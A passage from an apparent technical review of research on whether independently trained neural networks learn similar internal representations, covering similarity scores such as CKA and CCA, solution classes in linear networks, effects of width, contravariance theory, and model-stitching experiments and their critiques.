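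where c and Δ don't depend on the network. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The error grows quickly from there, since an L of only 0.01 already gives a square root of 0.14. Classifiers may do badly by this standard, because their later layers tend to bring images of the same class together. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, but they point out that many common regularization techniques push networks toward it. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotations align two seeds almost as well as unrestricted linear maps is at least consistent with the result.

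This definition allows for error in the representation, but the theorem still requires both networks to reach the exact minimum of the expected loss, which no real training run does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks whose outputs are only nearly equal.

Nelson and colleagues also propose using independent component analysis (ICA) to find a common basis. ICA finds directions along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. If a linear map takes one representation to the other with small error, applying ICA to each should make them match except for the order and sign of the directions. In their experiments, this removed much of the remaining linear difference between pretrained models. Because ICA computes the shared directions after training, the two networks' individual units can still be unmatched, as Brown and colleagues found for wide ResNets.

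## One function, many hidden representations

Even when two networks have the same outputs, linear identifiability allows their last hidden layers to differ by any invertible linear map. Such a map can change which inputs have similar activations, and hidden layers can also differ in other ways. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden representation can vary when the outputs are fixed, using the simplest network with a hidden layer, which has two weight matrices and no nonlinear function. The network multiplies its input x by W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies these by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. Because the hidden representation depends on W₁ alone, it can differ between networks that have the same product W₂W₁ and therefore the same outputs.

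### Changing the weights but not the output

For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. Suppose a network has two hidden units that copy its inputs x₁ and x₂, and its output is x₁ + 2x₂. If A triples the first hidden unit, the outgoing weights change from (1, 2) to (1/3, 2) and the output stays the same.

| Input | Hidden activations before | Hidden activations after | Output, before and after |
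|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | −3 |

Before the change, input 1 is 2 away from both input 2 and input 3. Afterwards, it is still 2 away from input 2 but 6 away from input 3. CCA gives the two versions a perfect score despite this change, while linear CKA falls to 0.78.

Other changes to the hidden layer also leave the output unchanged. The next table compares the original network with several altered versions, assuming that x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

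| Change to the hidden layer | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the activations | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply one unit by three | 1 | 0.78 |
| Copy one unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | 1 | 0.95 |
| Add an unrelated unit with an outgoing weight of zero | 1 | 0.82 |
| Add the same unit with activations ten times as large | 1 | 0.01 |

In the last row, two networks with identical outputs have a CKA of almost zero, although one contains all the units of the other. CCA is unaffected by the added unit only because the original network has just two directions to compare. If each network had its own unrelated third unit, the mean CCA correlation would fall to 0.67.

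### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues grouped the weights that minimize the training error into four classes, some of which contain others. Here X is the matrix of training inputs, W₁X contains the hidden activations, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

| Class | What the weights minimize besides the training error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
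| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | determined by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | determined by the training data |

Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its table of similarities between inputs, and task-agnostic if the table also depends on which of the possible weights the network has. A network's representation is guaranteed to be task-specific only in the last two classes.

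The example shows why. The squared weights add up to 7 in the original network and about 14.1 in the stretched one. The smallest possible total is 2√5 (about 4.5), which a network can reach only if its hidden layer keeps x₁ + 2x₂ and discards everything else. Distances in the hidden layer are then proportional to differences in output. In such a network, inputs 2 and 3 (outputs −1 and 1) are closer together than inputs 1 and 2 (outputs 3 and −1), the reverse of the original network.

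Two networks that both minimize the weight norm can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden activations. They would therefore have a CKA of 1, but their individual units need not match. If one network minimizes the weight norm and the other the representation norm, their similarities between inputs generally differ too, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The least-squares condition, by contrast, restricts only what the network does in input directions that never occur in training. Braun and colleagues demonstrated the freedom this leaves on a task in which the network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task while the hidden activations for the 16 items, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items close together in the hierarchy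 had similar activations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the activations reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the input vectors.

### One representation, different functions

Networks with the same hidden layer can compute different functions if their outgoing weights differ, even when the hidden representation is minimum-norm. For example, a network that outputs x₁ + 2x₂ and one that outputs −x₁ − 2x₂ can use the same minimum-norm W₁, with opposite signs in W₂.

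Braun and colleagues then simulated networks that drift at random among the solutions to a small regression task, and compared them with networks that computed the same function and networks that computed a different one. How well one hidden layer could linearly predict another depended mainly on each network's class of solution. Computing the same function improved the average prediction only slightly. Task-agnostic layers predicted others well because they retained more of the input, including parts the task didn't need, but task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones poorly.

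They also correlated the networks' tables of distances between inputs. The scores stayed constant between task-specific networks but fluctuated unpredictably if either network was task-agnostic. A high or low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each network is task-specific or task-agnostic.

### Noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues asked why networks would learn task-specific representations if many others work. Better performance on new inputs can't be the reason in these networks, because performance depends only on the product W₂W₁, and a network can have the best product with a task-agnostic hidden layer. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't force linear networks to learn similar representations, which bears on the suggestion that wide networks agree more because they are more accurate. Whatever makes a network accurate might still make its representation more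 similar to others.

Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the hidden layer either, since noise ξ in the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, which again depends only on the product. Noise in the weights is different. If random errors E₁ and E₂ are added to W₁ and W₂, the output changes by

E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x.

The first term grows with the hidden activations W₁x, and the second with the outgoing weights W₂. The third doesn't depend on the network's weights. For suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

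(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant) / 2P,

where P is the number of training examples. The networks most robust to weight noise are therefore exactly those with minimum representation norm. In the example, the first two terms add up to 13 for the original network and 44.1 for the stretched one, and the minimum is about 8.9.

To test nonlinear networks, the researchers trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network's outputs could change during this process, but its predicted digit stayed the same for every training image.

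They therefore also tested four changes that preserve the output exactly on the training data: rescaling units, duplicating units, adding units with outgoing weights of zero, and altering weights along input directions that never occur in the data, such as those from pixels that are always blank. With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights along unused input directions. Weight noise harmed networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units more than the originals, though duplication did less damage than the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

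These experiments agree with the linear theory, but they cover only a few ways of changing a network. They don't prove that robustness to weight noise determines a nonlinear network's representation, as it does in a linear network.

### A wider layer allows more scores

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how this freedom depends on width. They considered weight changes that preserve the output of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer for every possible input. The changes they catalogued affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing one of these steps. A feature here is one hidden unit's activations across all the inputs.

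Added features can have nonzero outgoing weights and still leave the output unchanged. For example, two added units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly, so they affect only the hidden representation.

To measure similarity, Theiss and colleagues correlated a layer's table of dot products between inputs with a fixed reference table, for example one from another network or a brain recording. They then asked how low and how high the correlation can go if the network's function stays the same. For ReLU networks and others whose units scale in the same way, they proved three results:

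- Any score attainable at one width is also attainable with one more unit, because the extra unit can simply stay inactive. The range therefore never shrinks as width grows.
- Each extra unit makes the range strictly wider until it reaches a limit, which happens at a finite width.
- The limit depends on the type of unit, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function the network computes.

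The range widens because a layer's table is the sum of its units' tables. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't affect the output, but it can add its own table to the sum at any strength. Enough of these units can contribute more to the layer's table than the units that produce the output.

In some cases the score can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1. This is possible when none of the P inputs is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. It usually holds if P is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, or up to 3,073 images for CIFAR-10. A width of

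N* + P(P − 1)/2 − 1

is then always sufficient, where N* is the smallest width to which these changes can reduce the network. That is 44 units beyond N* for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100. Imitating another network of the same type is easier. If the other network has L units, L extra units are enough to bring the score as close to 1 as desired, for any number of inputs. A network that needs 500 units could in this way look almost exactly like an unrelated 500-unit network if it had 1,000 units.

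Theiss and colleagues illustrated this with XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six different two-unit solutions, which fell into two families with different functions and nearly uncorrelated tables. By adding units, they constructed networks that had exactly the same function but nearly uncorrelated tables, and others that had different functions but highly correlated tables.

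### What is possible and what training selects

The range of attainable scores grows with width, yet trained networks agree more as they get wider. These findings are compatible because the range includes scores from every possible set of weights, and training produces only some of those sets.

Coin tosses show the same pattern. The share of heads can take 11 values with 10 tosses and 1,001 values with 1,000 tosses, but its typical deviation from one half falls from about 0.16 to 0.016. Likewise, a wide network could contain hundreds of strongly active units that don't affect its output, but random initialization followed by training may almost never produce such a network. Infinite-width theory involves averaging over many units, which is one reason to expect typical networks to become more alike even as the set of possible networks grows.

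Braun and colleagues did not study how training reaches one solution rather than another, but their results suggest several influences:

- **Initialization.** Their MNIST network started from small weights and learned a task-specific representation. Lazy training would instead keep the parts of the random starting representation that the task doesn't need.
- **Noise.** If noise during training favours weights that tolerate small errors, it should favour small activations and small outgoing weights. Gradient descent on small batches of data is noisy, but this noise differs from the independent errors assumed in the theorem.
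- **Regularization.** Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is the quantity that minimum weight-norm solutions minimize. Gradient descent may also favour simple solutions without an explicit penalty, a tendency known as implicit regularization.

Theiss and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, all minimum weight-norm versions of a ReLU network have the same table of similarities, and that widening the network beyond a sufficient width doesn't change it. Minimizing the norm removes from the table any units that don't affect the output, and weights each remaining feature according to its contribution to the output.

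A preference for small weights can remove differences only among networks that the catalogued changes can turn into one another, all of which compute the same function. The two families of XOR solutions would still differ even with their weights minimized. Independently trained networks usually differ at least slightly in their outputs, so this preference can remove only part of their disagreement.

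The wide residual networks of Nguyen and colleagues seem to show selection in practice. Penalizing layers dominated by a single component made representations from different seeds more similar without reducing accuracy. Ordinary training had therefore evidently settled on one of several solutions that performed about equally well.

None of this identifies the cause of the original width trend. Repeating the experiment with different strengths of weight decay and sizes of initial weights would help. If wide networks agree because their weights are small, the trend should depend on these settings.

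### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

The task itself may also affect how similar the representations are. In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi turned the principle into a set of theorems about networks with little redundancy.

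They distinguish two kinds of alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns the sums entering one layer's units into those entering the other's. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from scale. Their first theorem is that exact weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment of every used unit in the earlier layer. A ReLU unit is used if its incoming sum changes sign within the data and its output affects the next layer.

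The proof relies on the bend in a ReLU unit's response where its incoming sum crosses zero. Suppose the sums entering two units are z₁ and z₂ in network A, and z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ in network B. These layers are weakly aligned. But after the ReLU, A's response bends along z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's bends along z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂. No later linear map can move or remove these bends, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned as long as both networks use their units.

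The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of A's units have a match, where d is the width of the layer. Here m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of the same overall architecture can reach A's loss, so it measures how hard the task is for that layer.

In a second group of theorems, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at the end and have no redundant units, their earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for a set of weights with probability zero under a uniform distribution. Training doesn't draw weights uniformly, and they leave open whether it favours the exceptional cases. They also prove approximate versions, but have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so it's unclear how much unit matching the theorems guarantee in practice.

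The theory could also explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared basis in their vision transformers. They examined the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Yamins and Nayebi expect no preferred basis there, but they predict that units inside the blocks will match.

Theiss and colleagues object that the contravariance principle need not hold for networks with spare units. Developers usually train larger networks for harder tasks, so the number of possible solutions may not fall as tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi largely accept this objection for similarity tables and CKA. In their analysis, the task determines a core part of the table, but the remainder can dominate the score, and they propose removing that remainder before comparing networks. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much redundancy trained networks have.

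Yamins and Nayebi think m/d may often be moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving and so must be using much of their added capacity. They have not measured this ratio, but they suggest doing so by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. Raghu and colleagues replaced a 512-unit layer with 25 directions, which suggests considerable redundancy in at least some image networks, although the number of directions can differ from the number of used units.

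Contravariance Theory is consistent with the finding that wide networks agree more, but doesn't explain it. If a task requires a layer to use 100 units, the theorem guarantees a match for at least 78 percent of the units at width 128, but only about 10 percent at width 1,024. Actual agreement could still rise with width, since these are lower bounds. The guaranteed share would rise only if the number of required units grew faster than the width, which might happen if wider networks reach a lower loss that takes more units to achieve.

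The theory also assumes weak alignment in at least one layer, whereas the width experiments test how close networks come to it. Brown and colleagues' flat curve for unit matching is compatible with the theorem if their wide networks were not close enough to weak alignment or had many redundant units.

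## Swapping layers between networks as a test of shared function

Similarity scores compare activations, which can differ greatly between networks with the same output, as they did in the previous section's linear networks. Stitching tests function more directly. Researchers attach the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the combination still works. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak applied it to networks trained from different seeds in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021).

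### How stitching works

Take two trained networks, A and B, and a layer ℓ.

1. Cut both networks after layer ℓ, and keep B's early layers and A's late layers.
2. Freeze all their weights.
3. Put a small connecting layer, the stitch, between the two parts. Train only the stitch, on the ordinary training images and labels.
4. Measure the test error of the combined network and subtract A's own test error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

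The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the channels at each image position with weighted sums of those channels. It can reorder, rotate or stretch the channels but can't combine neighbouring positions into new features. Without a stitch, even two networks that differed only in the order of their units would fail the test. Retraining all of A's late layers would be too lenient, because they can learn to work with almost any input. Bansal and colleagues found that such retraining can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

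Li and colleagues' 2015 sparse map predicted one network's activations from the other's, whereas the stitch only has to lead to the correct final output. In the noisy version of the two-unit example, where the correct output is x₁ + x₂, a stitch can pass on B's first unit and drop the noise, and A's output layer can still compute the correct output. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the mean canonical correlation is only 0.5.

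### Seeds, training methods and widths

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different seeds for six architectures: a ResNet-18 at half, normal and double width, a 164-layer ResNet, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. They stitched each pair at a series of layers, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that almost any two networks trained by the same procedure can be stitched at every layer, a property they call stitching connectivity.

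They also stitched networks that differed in more than their seed, and compared the results with CKA.

| Networks | Stitching result | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | penalty up to 3 points | varies, can be 0 |
| Trained with and without labels, CIFAR-10 | penalty up to 3 points | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| Trained on more and fewer images | early layers trained on more images improve the other network | can be 0 |
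| Wider and narrower | wider early layers improve the narrower network | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The networks trained without labels used them only to fit a simple final classifier. When Bansal and colleagues stitched three such networks to an ordinary one on ImageNet, the penalty was up to 5 points.

The CKA of zero between networks trained from different seeds applies to the blocks of layers that Nguyen and colleagues found in large networks. A stitching layer can discard the direction that dominates CKA in those blocks if the task doesn't need it. It can also ignore random units added to a layer, as Bansal and colleagues point out.

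In a control experiment that stitched an untrained network to a trained one, the penalty was high in the later layers but low in the first few, where CKA was also fairly high. Successful stitching in early layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features.

In the width experiment, Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18s of 0.25, 1 and 2 times the usual width. Replacing a narrower network's early layers with those of a wider network improved it, but the reverse swap did not improve the wider network. They conclude that wider networks learn better versions of the same features. The narrow network's late layers can evidently use the wide network's features, though the combined network also has more capacity than the original narrow one. Because the experiment compares networks of different widths, it doesn't test whether two wide networks learn more similar representations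 than two narrow ones do.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Bansal and colleagues argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks deliberately trained to use different information. They made several training sets from MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. One was labelled by digit, with random colours, and another was labelled by colour, with random digits. A third had coloured backgrounds with no digit.

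They then attached the early layers of each network to the late layers of the digit network. They trained and tested the stitch on images in which each digit had its own colour, so either the digit's shape or its colour was enough to give the right answer. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, even when its early layers had not been trained on any digits.

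A colour network might still pass on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the stitching data too. They attached the colour-only network to one trained on ordinary grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images. The stitched network reached 100 percent accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0 percent for the digit network on its own task. Finally, they replaced the early layers with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one per class, and these also stitched successfully.

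The next table shows their results for larger networks, all ResNet-50s, as percentages of correct answers. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer helps, so networks have to rely more on shape.

| Early layers → late layers | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
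| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues think these combinations work largely because the early layers, or the noise used in their place, already separate the classes into clusters. Given enough dimensions, a linear map plus a shift can rearrange such clusters freely, so a stitch trained on labels only has to move each cluster to a position that the late layers assign to the right class. Consistent with this, stitching accuracy fell when they made the clusters noisier. They could also stitch a network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that it classified a 7 as an 8. This worked especially well in the later layers.

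Stitching two networks together at the last hidden layer may not test the second network at all. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) proved that if only a linear output layer follows a linear stitch, the best stitched network has the same error as the network that supplied the early layers. The stitch and the output layer combine into one new linear output layer, so the test only measures how well a linear classifier performs on the first network's features.

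The objection shows that a low penalty can't prove that ordinary networks with different seeds use the same information, but it doesn't show that they use different information. The birdsong and noise experiments also depart from the usual procedure, because they train the stitch on a task that the late layers never learned. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately, to rule out leaked information, and their first digit experiment followed the usual procedure. Stitching also doesn't always work. Noise failed before the first ImageNet block, and untrained networks did badly in the later layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues gave an earlier warning in *Model Stitching* (2022), where they obtained unexpectedly high accuracy with small ResNets, even when they fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another.

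Smith and colleagues also doubt that a gain in accuracy means the early layers are better. Attaching the digit network to the colour network raised accuracy at some layers, and so did attaching the colour network to the digit network, but they can't each be better than the other. Even stitching a network to itself raised accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' width experiment avoids this contradiction because only the wider early layers improved accuracy, but the extra trained layer may account for part of the gain.

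### A stitch that takes ignored differences into account

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the criticism and propose a stricter test that uses image differences that the first network ignores. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the first network's early layers produce nearly the same activations as they do for the original. They train the stitch on these artificial images and test it on ordinary ones.

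The stitched network also has to be trained to match the second network's output or hidden layers on the same artificial image, rather than the labels. If the first network only uses colour, an artificial image for a red 7 may be red but contain no 7. A second network that uses shape will respond to it differently than to the original image, so the stitch learns the wrong correspondence and does badly on real images.

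Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this method reduces the false matches that Smith and colleagues found. It also showed larger differences than ordinary stitching did between standard networks and those trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. However, the artificial images may look nothing like photographs, so two networks that use the same cues on real images might respond differently to the artificial ones and seem less similar than they are.

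### Testing similarity scores against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates similarity scores by comparing them with network behaviour. A good score should change when a representation loses something that affects behaviour (sensitivity), and stay nearly the same when a change to the representation doesn't affect behaviour (specificity).

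The specificity test used five pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, distinguishing layer 7 from layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance, the misfit after the best rotation, could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

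To test sensitivity, they removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, until the change exceeded the usual distance between two networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to detect whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy started at 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

| Score | Components removed before the change exceeds the seed distance | Classifier accuracy at that point |
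|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA stayed within the range normally seen between different seeds while most of the information about sentiment disappeared. PWCCA was the most sensitive of the three but the least specific.

The specificity test assumes that networks from different seeds are similar, which is what the width experiments were meant to measure. Ding and colleagues therefore also ran a test that doesn't assume this. They took the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference and checked whether the representations furthest from it also differed most from it in accuracy. Across 30,480 examples, Procrustes distance did consistently well, and CKA and the CCA measures showed the weaknesses that the first tests suggested. The measures sometimes predicted how well a network would do on unfamiliar kinds of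 data, where networks from different seeds can differ considerably, but on one set of models none did significantly better than chance.

Accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour, because two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, therefore also compares similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions.

Because of these weaknesses, the PWCCA distances reported by Morcos and colleagues may include many differences that don't affect behaviour, while the CKA values near 1 reported by Kornblith and colleagues may miss some that do. Agreement rises with width on both measures, which is reassuring, but neither result shows that wider networks behave more alike.

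### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They define both terms through information. Let X be the input, Y the correct answer, and Z₁ and Z₂ the two representations. The quantity I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y for someone who already knows Z₁. Two representations are functionally similar for the task Y if

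I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

and representationally similar if

I(Z₂; X | Z₁) = I(Z₁; X | Z₂) = 0.

Two representations are functionally similar if they contain the same information about the answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the whole input. If the input determines the answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks might both keep everything the task requires while only one keeps the colour of the background.

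This result is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that two linear networks could have the same hidden layer but different outputs, because the two studies use "function" in different senses. Almudévar and Ortega's definition concerns what an ideal output layer could extract from a representation. By that standard, the two linear networks are functionally similar, because a suitable output layer could compute either network's answer from either hidden layer. Braun and colleagues compared the outputs that the networks actually produce.

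Because real output layers are not ideal, Almudévar and Ortega also measure usable information, which is the information a limited family of predictors can extract. They proved that, for a given family of stitches, the usable information about Y that Z₂ has and Z₁ lacks equals the rise in the usual training loss when the best stitch replaces Z₂ with Z₁, or zero if the loss doesn't rise. One stitch tests only one direction, so two layers are functionally similar only if the loss rises little in both directions. The wide and narrow networks of Bansal and colleagues would fail this requirement if the narrow layers lacked information that the wide network needed.

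In practice, Almudévar and Ortega measure the similarity of two layers by the share of each layer's variance that a map from the other can predict, taking the lower of the two shares. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As similarity approached 1, stitching became almost certain to preserve more than 95 percent of the original accuracy, but many pairs with low similarity stitched just as well.

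The guarantee strictly applies only when the match is perfect. Suppose a network's answer depends on a direction that carries 1 percent of a layer's variance, and the other layer contains everything except that direction. The predicted share is 0.99, but a stitched network could do no better than guessing. CKA's poor sensitivity in Ding and colleagues' tests is a less extreme case of the same problem.

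### From alignment to stitching

Insulla and colleagues proved a bound that covers imperfect matches. For a linear stitch and a squared-error loss,

stitched error ≤ (√R + κ√Ã)².

Here R is the second network's own error, and Ã is the variance in its layer that a linear map from the first network can't predict. The constant κ is the largest factor by which the later layers can magnify the distance between two sets of activations.

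The proof starts with the stitch that best reproduces the second network's activations. If its mean squared error is Ã, the later layers can turn this into a mean squared output difference of at most κ²Ã. To get the bound on the stitched network's error, the proof adds the square root of κ²Ã to the square root of the second network's own error, R, and squares the sum. If R is 0.04 and Ã is 0.01, the bound is 0.09 when κ is 1 and 1.44 when κ is 10. Deep networks can have a large κ, which makes the bound too loose to be of much use.

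Insulla and colleagues describe this as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. The quantity in the bound is closely related to CKA, but it weights the shared directions by their variance in the second network only. Like Almudévar and Ortega, they conclude that alignment is sufficient for stitching but not necessary. The bound therefore can't explain why networks with a CKA near zero sometimes stitch well.

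### Testing the width claim by stitching

A functional test of the width claim would stitch together networks of equal width trained from several seeds, in both directions and at many layers, and repeat this over a wide range of widths. If wider networks share more of what they compute, stitching should reduce performance less as width grows.

Penalties could fall with width simply because wider networks get a more powerful stitch. A 1×1 convolution between two layers of 64 channels has 4,096 weights, and one between layers of 512 channels has 262,144. To measure this effect, researchers would need to stitch untrained early layers at every width. They would also need to stitch each network to itself to see how much the extra layer improves accuracy. They could also restrict the stitch to reorderings or rotations, as Bansal and colleagues suggest.

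Experiments would also need to control for accuracy, for example by comparing wide and narrow networks at the same test error. A low penalty would still leave open whether the networks use the same information. The artificial images of Athanasiadis and colleagues could help test this, as could comparing the networks' individual predictions on unfamiliar kinds of images.

The closest experiment so far seems to be that of Bansal and colleagues, who stitched together ResNet-18s trained from different seeds at half, one and two times the usual width. The penalties were small at all three widths, so greater width could reduce them only slightly. If even narrow networks are this easy to stitch, the rise in CKA with width may mostly concern parts of the representation that the task doesn't need. But three widths with one pair of networks each are too few to establish a trend, and Bansal and colleagues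 did not set out to measure one. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Athanasiadis and colleagues varied the width of the standard architectures they used, and Almudévar and Ortega pooled their results across architectures.
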